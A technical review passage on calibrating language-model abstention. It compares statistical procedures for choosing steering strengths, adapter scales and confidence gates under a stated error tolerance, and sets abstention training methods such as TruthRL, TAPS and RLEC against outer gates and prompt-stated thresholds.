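CARE's gains at strict tolerances were less consistent in a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. After maths training, CARE covered only 0.7% of maths questions at 5% risk, but 37.7% at 10% risk, where RLCR covered none. After training on HotpotQA, CARE covered 58.2% of HotpotQA questions at 5% risk and RLCR again covered none, but RLCR covered more questions from other sets, 7.8% against CARE's 5.0%.

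## How is a setting chosen to meet a stated risk tolerance?

If a user accepts at most 5% wrong answers, a developer can test several steering strengths, adapter scales or gate thresholds on labelled questions, discard those whose true error rate might exceed 5%, and keep the one that answers the most questions. The observed error rate alone is a poor guide because a setting can do well by luck, which becomes more likely as the developer tries more settings. The same test works for all three kinds of setting, but takes much less computation for a gate. Steering and adapters also violate an assumption of conformal risk control, a popular alternative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that people still tune steering strengths ad hoc.

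### Testing a short list

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a series of statistical tests. For abstention, the procedure is:

1. Write down a short list of settings.
2. Run each one on the same labelled questions. These must have played no part in building the vector, training the adapter or drawing up the list.
3. For each setting, count the answers (n) and the wrong answers (k), and compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
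4. Correct for the number of settings. If the whole procedure may fail with probability δ and there are m settings, allow each bound to fail with probability δ/m. This is the Bonferroni correction.
5. Among the settings whose bound is at most ε, keep the one with the highest coverage.
6. If none passes, abstain on everything.

The exact bound for counts of right and wrong answers, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the risk u at which so few errors would be just barely plausible:

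P(at most k errors in n answers, if the risk is u) = δ/m

Here is a made-up example with 500 questions, ε = 5%, δ = 5% and five steering strengths, so each bound has 99% confidence:

| Strength | Answered | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 60 | 12.0% | 15.8% | no |
| 1 | 390 | 12 | 3.1% | 5.8% | no |
| 2 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 4.8% | yes |
| 3 | 240 | 3 | 1.3% | 4.1% | yes |
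| 4 | 80 | 0 | 0.0% | 5.6% | no |

The developer would choose strength 2, with 60% coverage. Strength 1 has an observed risk below 5%, but its true risk could still be higher than 5%. At strength 4, the model made no mistakes but answered too few questions to show that its risk is within the tolerance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with probability of at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is within the tolerance. The developer can therefore pick any of them, even if the choice is based on coverage measured on the same questions.

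The guarantee holds for new questions from the same source and for the exact model tested. Retraining an adapter produces a new model that needs its own test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling its three training runs as well as the questions.

### How many answers does the test need?

If a setting's true risk is 5%, it gives n answers without an error with probability .95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so certifying a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 answers without an error. With five settings, the probability has to be below 1% for each, which takes 90 answers. Every error raises the requirement:

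| Wrong answers | Answers needed with one setting | Answers needed for each of five settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 | 93 | 130 |
| 2 | 124 | 165 |
| 5 | 208 | 259 |

Five errors in 208 answers is an observed risk of 2.4%, less than half the tolerance. Only answered questions count, so a setting with 16% coverage needs about 560 labelled questions to produce 90 answers. Testing more settings requires relatively few extra answers per setting. With 100 settings, each needs 149 error-free answers.

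The choice of bound can matter more than the number of settings. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed risk. With no errors and a single setting, it needs 600 answers to certify a risk of at most 5%, about ten times as many as the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) compares both bounds and says Clopper–Pearson is often more suitable when the system accepts few answers.

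### Testing in a fixed order

A developer who can guess which settings are safest can avoid the Bonferroni correction by using fixed-sequence testing, which is also part of *Learn then Test*. The developer orders the settings in advance, starting with those guessed to be safest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the earliest bad one in the order, which has probability at most δ.

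In the example, the natural order runs from strength 4 down to 0. The 95% bounds for strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 3.7%, 3.2%, 3.9% and 4.9%, so all four pass. Only strength 0 fails. The developer can now use strength 1, which raises coverage from 60% to 78% with the same data.

The order in which settings are tested must not depend on the test results, and the search ends if the first setting fails. If strength 4 had given only 40 answers, all correct, the bound on its error rate would have been 7.2%, and the procedure would have stopped without selecting a setting. MAPIE, an open-source library, offers a version that learns the order from separate data. Its example controls a classifier's precision and sets aside 30% of the calibration data to order 100 thresholds.

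Fixed-sequence testing doesn't require risk to fall steadily along the order. By contrast, *COIN* (2025), a method for gating answers, keeps the loosest gate whose Clopper–Pearson bound is within the tolerance, on the grounds that risk "typically" doesn't fall as the gate loosens. The inversions Cacioli found in DeepSeek-R1 are exceptions to this.

### One run for a gate, a new run for each strength

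Testing an outer gate takes little compute because the gate doesn't change the model's answers. The developer runs the model once, records each answer's score and whether it is right, and can then compute coverage and risk at every threshold. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the same method to decide when to intervene in a model's output, computing the loss at all thresholds from one pass per example.

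Each new steering strength or adapter scale can change the replies, so the model has to generate them again and someone has to grade any that changed. With 1,000 questions, testing five strengths takes 5,000 replies, while testing 100 gates can reuse the same 1,000 replies.

The developer can test strengths and gates on the same data. If they also record confidence scores in each of the five runs, they can try 20 gates at each strength. This gives 100 combinations without generating more replies, but each combination then needs 149 error-free answers instead of 90. Alternatively, the developer can explore freely on one set of questions, choose one setting, and test only that setting on a second set. The final test then needs only 59 error-free answers, but if the setting fails, there is no second choice.

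### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the average loss instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) assigns each question i a loss Lᵢ, here between 0 and 1, and picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as if it had the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the rule allows up to 24 wrong answers on 500 questions at ε = 5%, since (24 + 1)/501 is just under 5%.

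The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next question, averaged over all the samples of questions the developer might have drawn, is at most ε. This is weaker than the guarantee from *Learn then Test*. For example, if ε is 5%, and half the samples lead to a setting with a 3% loss and half to one with a 7% loss, the guarantee holds because the average is 5%, but the developer has a 50% chance of getting a setting that exceeds the tolerance.

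Conformal risk control makes two main assumptions. The labelled questions and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that making the setting more cautious never increases the loss on any question.

An outer gate meets the second condition if the loss counts wrong answers that the gate releases. Raising the gate can turn a released wrong answer into an abstention, but never the reverse. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer can therefore only fall or stay the same. Selective risk can still rise, as it did for the ten answers from the first section:

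| Gate | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| .35 | 8 | 3 | 30% | 38% |
| .55 | 6 | 1 | 10% | 17% |
| .75 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| .82 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly equals coverage times selective risk, so limiting that share can still leave selective risk high when coverage is low. If a system answers 40% of all questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong, its selective risk is 12.5%.

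*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which actions a phone-operating agent may carry out by itself. The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the agent executes it. Feng, Du and colleagues write that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of the agent's autonomous actions on average, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the agent executes half of its proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

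### Why steering and adapters break the assumption

Steering and adapter scaling can change a model's answers, so even the share of all questions answered wrongly may not change monotonically with strength. Suppose a model answers a question correctly at strength 0, answers it wrongly at strength 1 and abstains at strength 2. Its loss on that question goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

Such changes do happen. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama 3.2 1B on commonsense and maths questions at strengths from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy rose and then began to fall, so the strength affected which answers were right. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, a vector meant to increase abstention made the model answer 13 questions it had abstained on. Changing an adapter's scale can also reverse the model's decision whether to answer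 a question, as in the earlier example where coverage rose from 75% to 100% before falling to 50%.

A developer could avoid a non-monotone loss by having the unsteered model write the answers and using the steered model only to decide whether to release them. If the vector lowers every question's margin in proportion to the steering strength, each answer is withheld above some strength, so the loss is monotone. However, a gate outside the model could do the same thing without steering.

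*Conformal Risk Control* proves that, without monotonicity, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) attribute this to the search selecting a bad setting by chance. They revisit an example in which every setting except the last is equally bad and the errors at different settings are independent.

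Suppose the bad settings all have a true loss of 10%, the tolerance is 5% and there are 100 labelled questions. A bad setting passes if it makes at most four errors, which happens 2.4% of the time. With five independent bad settings, at least one passes 11% of the time. Otherwise the rule falls back on the last setting, which abstains on everything, so the expected loss is about 1.1%. With 100 independent bad settings, at least one passes 91% of the time, and the expected loss is 9.1%, almost twice the tolerance. Real strengths are less independent, since neighbouring strengths usually produce similar answers to the same questions.

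### What the newer methods offer

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the damage is limited if the list is short and the sample large. For m settings and n independently drawn questions, with a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the tolerance by at most

D = √( ln(2m) / 2n ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n · ln(2m) ) )

provided the most cautious setting is truly within the tolerance. Aiming for ε − D instead of ε therefore restores the guarantee, as long as the most cautious setting meets this lower target too. If it abstains on everything, its share of wrong answers is zero, so it does.

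With five strengths and 1,000 questions, D is 4.1 percentage points, so a developer who wants at most 5% wrong answers would have to aim for 0.9%. With 10,000 questions, D falls to 1.3 points and the target rises to 3.7%. The correction is safe, but it makes the target much stricter when the sample is small. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that, for this selection rule, the excess can be of this order in the worst case.

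Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with selective risk directly. He assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and ε to an abstention, so the average loss is at most ε exactly when the selective risk is at most ε. This loss isn't monotone even for an outer gate, because withholding a right answer raises it from 0 to ε.

He replaces monotonicity with stability, which means that removing one question from the sample should hardly change the risk of the chosen setting. For a gate, the expected excess over the tolerance is at most

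2 · max(ε, 1 − ε) · E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves in the ranking when one question is removed. If ε is 10%, n is 1,000 and K averages 3, the excess is at most 0.54 percentage points.

Angelopoulos tested the method on an image classifier with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy. He estimated the excess at 0.6 points by resampling the images. Choosing the threshold without a correction gave an accuracy slightly below 90%, and correcting for the estimated excess brought it slightly above. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, as expected from its stronger guarantee. The resampling estimate has no proven guarantee of its own.

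His main theorem applies to any kind of setting, including steering strengths. A developer could record the results at each strength, then check how the chosen strength changes when each question is left out in turn, without running the model again.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with the safest setting and move towards less cautious ones, stopping before the first that exceeds the tolerance. They tested this on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they split into single claims and filtered by confidence. The share of false claims among those kept stayed within every target they tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*. The proof assumes that each question's loss changes gradually with the setting, which isn't true when a model switches from a wrong answer to an abstention at some strength.

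They also propose a way to reuse labelled replies from a safe model to judge a changed one. A user sets a cap β, and the deployed system gives each reply a probability proportional to

min( p_new, β · p_safe )

Suppose a reply has a probability of .2 under the safe model and .6 under the new one. With β = 2, the system caps the reply's probability at .4, twice the safe model's, before rescaling. A small β gives nearly the safe model, and a large β gives nearly the new one. To estimate the risk, the method reweights the safe model's replies, so an error that the capped system makes half as often as the safe model does counts half as much.

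For steering or adapters, reweighting the safe model's graded replies could avoid the need to generate and grade new ones at every setting, although the changed model would still have to compute probabilities for the old replies. The safe model must already be within the tolerance, and it must answer some questions, because a model that always abstains gives no answers to reweight. Prinster and colleagues tested the capped system on selecting training data and designing sequences, but not on abstention.

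*Learn then Test* with exact bounds is the simpler choice when there are only a handful of steering strengths or adapter scales to choose from. It makes no assumption about how risk changes with the setting, and it limits the probability that risk exceeds the tolerance, rather than only the average risk. The newer methods are more attractive when an average guarantee is enough and higher coverage matters more.

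### The least any method must withhold

Some tolerances are out of reach at high coverage, however well the developer chooses the setting. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and suppose a method leaves the answers unchanged and releases a share c of them. As the first section explained, even a perfect confidence score then gives a precision of at most (1 − μ)/c. The tolerance requires a precision of at least 1 − ε, so

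1 − ε ≤ (1 − μ) / c

and solving for the share withheld gives

1 − c ≥ (μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this bound as a check before any calibration. On TriviaQA, five open-weight models had an average error rate of 44.1%. To reduce the risk to 10%, a method must abstain on at least (.441 − .10)/.90 = 37.9% of questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error rate was 80.4% and the minimum abstention rate was 78.2%.

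The best score Kotte tested on TriviaQA was based on agreement among sampled answers. Its AUROC was .82, so a gate using it would have to withhold more answers than this minimum. If an adapter cut the TriviaQA error rate from 44.1% to 35%, the minimum would fall to 27.8%.

Kotte also tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and tolerance (up to 20%). Only 51 to 80 passed (7% to 11%), depending on the statistical bound. None of these exceeded its tolerance on the test questions in the main run. At a tolerance of 40%, 13% of the question-answering combinations passed. Abstaining on everything is therefore common when the model is often wrong and the tolerance is strict.

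### A rule for choosing an adapter's scale

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, apply a similar procedure to LoRA scales, but for a different kind of risk. They trained adapters to improve Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on logic questions. These models answer every question, so the selective risk is simply their error rate. The rule instead limits the regression rate, which is the share of questions the original model got right that the adapted model gets wrong. It works as follows:

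1. Test the scales γ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on calibration questions.
2. Compute an upper bound on the regression rate at each scale, using Wilson's formula and a Bonferroni correction for four settings.
3. Choose the largest scale for which this bound, and the bounds at all smaller scales, are at most 10%.
4. If no scale qualifies, use γ = 0, the original model.

Of 24 trained adapters, 17 kept the full scale of 1, six got 0.75 and one got 0.5. Average accuracy was 8.0 percentage points higher than without an adapter, but only 0.4 points higher than with a fixed scale of 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of adapters with an observed regression rate above 10% fell from four to one. That adapter reached 10.11% on the final test questions, so the rule did not meet its criterion of keeping every adapter at or below 10%.

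A miss this small may be sampling noise, and even a valid 95% procedure can fail in one case out of 20. But Wilson's bound is only approximate and can be too lenient. With a single setting and no errors, it certifies a risk of at most 5% at 95% confidence after 52 answers, while an exact bound requires 59. A setting with a true risk of 5% gives 52 error-free answers 6.9% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. The rule's Bonferroni correction is also unnecessarily strict, because requiring every smaller scale to pass already amounts to testing in a fixed order, which needs no such correction.

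To use this rule for abstention, a developer would have to replace the regression rate with selective risk and Wilson's bound with the exact one. If no scale passes, the system should abstain on everything instead of falling back to the original model (γ = 0). That model's regression rate is zero by definition, but its selective risk may be far above the tolerance.

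## Is this better than a threshold outside the model or in the prompt?

On current evidence, changing the model is rarely better than adding a good outer gate. A gate can choose which answers to withhold about as well as TruthRL, and a user can change its threshold without retraining. TruthRL still has lower risk than a gate on the original model because it gives better answers, but ordinary training for accuracy has much the same benefit. In published results for Gemma 3 27B, steering withheld wrong answers only slightly more often than chance, although that experiment was designed to test what drives abstention, not to reduce errors. A threshold in the prompt has almost no effect on small open models without special training, and the one method that has trained a model to follow such a threshold does about as well as an outer gate.

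### Better answers or better abstentions?

Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly treats it like a right one. A model could therefore improve the second score by withholding answers at random. At matched coverage, both methods abstain equally often, so the value assigned to an abstention doesn't affect which one scores better.

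With coverage fixed, a method can lower risk only by getting more answers right or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose the original model answers E of N questions wrongly. The number of wrong answers that remain is

E − (answers corrected − answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by the cN questions that still get an answer gives the formula from the first section:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

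Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, G_ans measures net corrections, and G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong. Withholding answers at random gives a G_dis of r₀ on average, so a method's G_dis must exceed r₀ to show that it selects which answers to withhold better than chance.

Results can depend heavily on the gate, as they do for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. TruthRL answers 72.7% of these questions, and the original model gets 39.8% of them wrong. This error rate and the first two risks in the table follow from the formula. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked in a second prompt whether its answer is right.

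| Method at 72.7% coverage | G_ans | G_dis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on token probabilities | 0 | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Gate on P(True) | 0 | 75.4% | 26.4% |
| Gate on semantic entropy | 0 | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| TruthRL | 6.1% | 86.2% | 16.2% |

TruthRL's risk is 22 points lower than the weakest gate's, and 16 of those points come from its choice of which answers to withhold. Its risk is 5.9 points lower than the semantic entropy gate's, and all of that difference comes from better answers.

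On average over three models and three question sets, TruthRL and the semantic entropy gate are again almost equal at choosing which answers to withhold (84.3% and 84.6%), and TruthRL's net corrections amount to 5.1% of its answers. The gate on token probabilities scores 59%, little better than the roughly 55% expected from withholding at random. This may be because these models reason before they answer, and once the reasoning has reached an answer, the model can give it a high probability even if it is wrong. Abstention training therefore looks much better when it is compared with a weak gate like this instead of a good one.

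### Training for accuracy, then adding a gate

If TruthRL's remaining advantage lies in its answers, a model trained only to answer well should be able to match it. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select":

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The prompt doesn't offer the option to abstain.
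2. Fit a confidence score to the trained model. The score that worked best overall was a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the response, trained on answers labelled right or wrong.
3. Release the answers that score above a threshold.

The table compares TAPS with three abstention training methods, all starting from the same models and using the same training questions. R-Tuning is supervised, while TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning. UCPO recalculates how strongly to encourage abstention as training goes on. Coverage is the same for all methods within a row but differs between rows.

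| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Gate on the original model (semantic entropy) | TAPS (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A gate on the original model has lower risk than R-Tuning and UCPO, without any training of the answering model. Its risk is 4.4 points higher than TruthRL's, but training for accuracy reduces risk by slightly more than that. TAPS's mean risk is 8.1 points below R-Tuning's, 9.4 below UCPO's and 1.5 below TruthRL's. The TruthRL figure is an average over three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

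TAPS's average lead of 1.5 points in risk is a weak basis for preferring it to TruthRL. TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its lead comes entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. The practical difference is that TAPS can operate at any coverage, while the coverage of TruthRL's three versions differed by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

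Training for accuracy can also damage the scores a gate relies on. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but in Llama 3.1 8B it often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe was affected less, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the worse ranking, so average risk across all coverage levels fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and score.

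### Using an adapter as the gate

A LoRA adapter can also judge answers from outside the answering model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this with Qwen3 14B, alongside reinforcement learning runs that trained an adapter to abstain. For the outside judge, it left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate adapter on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether a proposed answer was right. The system released an answer only if this adapter's calibrated probability that it was right was above the threshold.

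The selector clearly improved on a gate that used the original model's calibrated P(True). These are the results per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, pooled over thresholds of .65 and .85 and three training runs:

| Gate | Answers released | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's P(True) | 202 | 156 | 46 |
| LoRA selector | 309 | 264 | 45 |

The selector released over 100 more right answers without releasing more wrong ones. Moving a threshold on the old score probably could not have done this. On Natural Questions, the selector also did better than the P(True) gate but worse than abstaining on everything.

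The reinforcement learning runs differed in how many responses each update compared, how many thresholds the model was trained on for each question, and whether the penalty depended on the stated threshold. None of these changes consistently improved results. The two uses of an adapter had different training procedures and budgets, so the comparison between them isn't fair. But it is the most direct evidence so far that an adapter can help more when used to judge answers than when used to make the model abstain.

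### Which answers did steering withhold?

The same accounting works for the steering experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Per 1,000 questions, the coverage and precision that Gemma 3 27B reached with the strongest push in each direction give:

| | Pushed towards high confidence | Pushed towards low confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 930 | 335 | 595 |
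| Right | 930 × .537 = 499 | 335 × .592 = 198 | 301 |
| Wrong | 431 | 137 | 294 |

Going from the first setting to the second therefore withholds about 301 right and 294 wrong answers, so 294/595 = 49% of the withheld answers are wrong. If the same number were withheld at random, 46% would be wrong, which is the error rate at the first setting. If they were chosen perfectly, 431/595 = 72% would be wrong.

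The calculation assumes that the published percentages, which are averages over layers 30 to 40, can stand in for a single setting. It also assumes that the questions Gemma still answered at the second setting were among those it answered at the first, and that its answers stayed the same. If some answers changed, part of the difference in accuracy comes from those changes, not from the choice of what to withhold. This is a real concern, since adding the option to abstain changed Gemma's preferred answer on 22.5% of the questions it went on to answer. The sample is also small. Gemma answered 33.5% of 500 test questions, or about 168 per layer, so the 59.2% has a standard error of almost four points.

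Whether a threshold outside the model would have done better than steering depends on how well Gemma's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. For this ranking, a table in the paper's supplement gives an AUROC of .631 on the 1,000 test questions and the main text gives .62, but the supplement's paragraph on calibration gives .81 without explaining the difference. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cut the 930 answers to 335 would have a precision of about 66% with an AUROC of .631 and about 83% with an AUROC of .81. Both are above the 59% that steering achieved, but they are rough estimates, since nobody has tested such a threshold on the same answers.

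This doesn't show how well steering could reduce errors if it were tuned to do so. The team built the vector only from questions Gemma had answered correctly. That suited a test of whether confidence causes abstention, but it removed the contrast between right and wrong answers that a vector for reducing errors would need. The team also didn't choose the layer or strength to improve precision, and the averages include layers where steering worked less well.

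Other vectors have been more selective. With Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" vector, for example, Gemma 3 12B withheld about 72 wrong answers and only five right ones. But those were only about one in twenty of its answers, and a gate might also be selective when it has to remove only the least confident answers. A fair test would tune the steering vector on one set of questions, then use another set to compare it with a good gate at the same coverage.

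### Writing the threshold into the prompt

A line in the prompt such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" would be the easiest control to use, because it needs no training, steering or scoring. In the earlier tests, GPT-4o and three other models became more cautious at higher thresholds but followed them only loosely. Smaller models hardly follow them.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt said that a right answer scored one point, a wrong one zero and an abstention t points, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above t. At t = .75, these models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising t from .5 to .9, which makes abstaining worth more,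 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 with it.

The models therefore responded to being given the option to abstain, not to the threshold's value. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one. No sensible policy would produce this if the model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the threshold t.

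Poor knowledge of their own confidence only partly explains why models fail to follow a stated threshold. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, and asked whether to give it under the stated rule, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged .037. The scale is harsh, since even a model that followed the rule gradually could score as low as .22, but .037 is well below that.

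A gate outside the model avoids the inconsistency because raising its threshold can only withhold more answers. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on the test questions, the gate clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = .5, but its advantage was uncertain at .75 and small at .9. When Moon calibrated the gate on one question set and used it on another, it did worse than the prompt at .75.

### Why training on stated thresholds failed at first

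Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, but it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3 4B on maths problems, giving each question a random threshold t and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. They then trained the model to state its confidence instead, and used a rule outside the model to decide whether to release the answer.

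He and colleagues found a simpler explanation: GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a fixed penalty, had also erased the threshold from the learning signal. This happens in every group with only two different rewards. Take a group of eight responses, of which four are wrong answers and four are abstentions:

| Threshold in the prompt | Reward for a wrong answer | Its advantage in GRPO | Without the division | Without the division, rewards × (1 − threshold) |
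|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | −0.11 | −1 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| .5 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| .9 | −9 | −1 | −4.50 | −0.45 |

In the third column, a wrong answer is equally bad at every threshold, so training doesn't push the model to answer less often at .9 than at .1. Groups with all three outcomes would preserve some of the difference between thresholds, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

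RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. The penalty then grows without limit as the target p approaches 1. It is 99 at a target of .99, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)ᵇ, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The multiplier is always positive, so it doesn't change the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Raising b gradually lets the model learn the difference between targets early on and keeps training stable later.

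Experiments with parts of the method support this account. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again abstained equally often at every target. With b fixed at 0, it learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished them. Fixing b at 1 gives the same payoffs as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which may be one reason that paper's reinforcement learning runs showed no consistent gains, though they were also much shorter.

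### How well does RLEC follow its target?

RLEC's model, trained from Qwen3 4B, does respond to the number in the prompt. Across eight sets of questions on maths, science and facts, raising the target from .1 to .9 increases abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Per 1,000 questions, the higher target withholds about 138 more right answers and 162 more wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore make up 54% of the additional abstentions, compared with 32% of the answers given at the lower target. This is much more selective than steering was in Gemma, although some of the selectivity may come from abstaining more on the harder question sets rather than from separating right and wrong answers within each set.

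On average, the model misses the highest target by nine points. It meets the low targets easily, but they don't really test it, because it gets 57% right even when it has to answer every question. A larger model, trained from Qwen3 30B, comes much closer. Pooled over all questions, its accuracy is only 0.1 points below the target on average.

The pooled results hide a failure on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the 4B model gets 4.75% right when it has to answer. Over the ten targets from 0 to .9, its accuracy is on average 38.1 points below the target, compared with 40.7 points if it had abstained at random. For the 30B model, the shortfalls are 36.8 and 37.5 points. Changing the target therefore does little to make the remaining answers to these questions more accurate.

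He and colleagues also compared RLEC with an outer gate. The gate used RLCR, the method that trains a model to state its confidence, and released an answer if the stated confidence was at least p. The payoff below is 1 − p for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over all questions and targets:

| Model and method | Average shortfall below target | Average payoff |
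|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLEC | 1.3 points | .214 |
| 4B, gate on stated confidence | 9.0 points | .235 |
| 30B, RLEC | 0.1 points | .261 |
| 30B, gate on stated confidence | 2.5 points | .236 |

The smaller model's 9.0-point shortfall probably arose because its gate released no answers at the .9 target, not because it let through too many errors. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a system answers nothing, so a gate that met every other target but released no answers at .9 would get a shortfall of 90/10 = 9.0 points. Exactly this figure appears for four of the eight question sets. If so, the gate was too strict at one target, and a developer with labelled questions could fix this by lowering the threshold.

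With the 30B model, RLEC did better on both measures, but the gate again used the stated confidence without adjustment. The risk–coverage curves, which don't depend on that choice, were similar. RLEC had slightly lower risk when all questions were pooled, and the gate had slightly lower risk when each question set counted equally. RLEC had a clearer advantage in range, because it could reach lower coverage and, on maths competition problems, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target went up in steps of .01. The gate had few settings because RLCR's model stated its confidence only in tenths. All these results come from one training run per method.

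Moon had less success with OLMo 3 7B. After training at two thresholds, the model didn't follow new ones consistently. After training at four, it answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions didn't match the rule it was trained on closely enough to pass a test chosen in advance. Part of the difference may be that RLEC draws its targets from the whole range between 0 and .9.

### The case for changing the model

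Steering, abstention training and RLEC need no separate scoring step. The semantic entropy gate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments drew ten extra answers per question, and P(True) and the LoRA selector each need another pass through a model. A model that abstains straight away also avoids spending time on an answer that the gate would discard. But these methods save little compared with a probe, which adds only a small classifier to activations the model has already computed. The probe was also the most reliable score in TAPS.

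A model can also abstain more helpfully than a simple gate, because it can withhold only the uncertain part of an answer, while the gate replaces the whole answer with a fixed phrase. For example, when asked to name Barack Obama's children, a model might answer, "He has two, and one is called Malia, but I'm not sure about the other." Zhang and colleagues' grading instructions count such a reply as an abstention, so their figures don't measure the value of the partial answer. A program could prompt the model to write a reply like this after the gate has rejected its answer, but that would require another pass.

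The most important argument for training a model to abstain is that it might improve the answers, or the choice of which to withhold, in ways that separate training and gating can't. TruthRL's slight lead over TAPS on two of three models leaves this possible. Moon also cites a finding that Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty, beats an external threshold at high penalties. Users who can tolerate very little risk may therefore benefit from a model trained for their case, even if they lose the ability to adjust it.

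Developers could also combine a trained model with a threshold outside it. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL's version of Qwen3 8B to withhold some of the answers it still gave. At low coverage, this combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA, and the two were about equal on TriviaQA. At higher coverage, TAPS was better on Natural Questions and PopQA. The combination can't exceed TruthRL's own coverage, because the probe can only withhold answers, not add them.

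## What happens with new questions, updated models and other behaviour?

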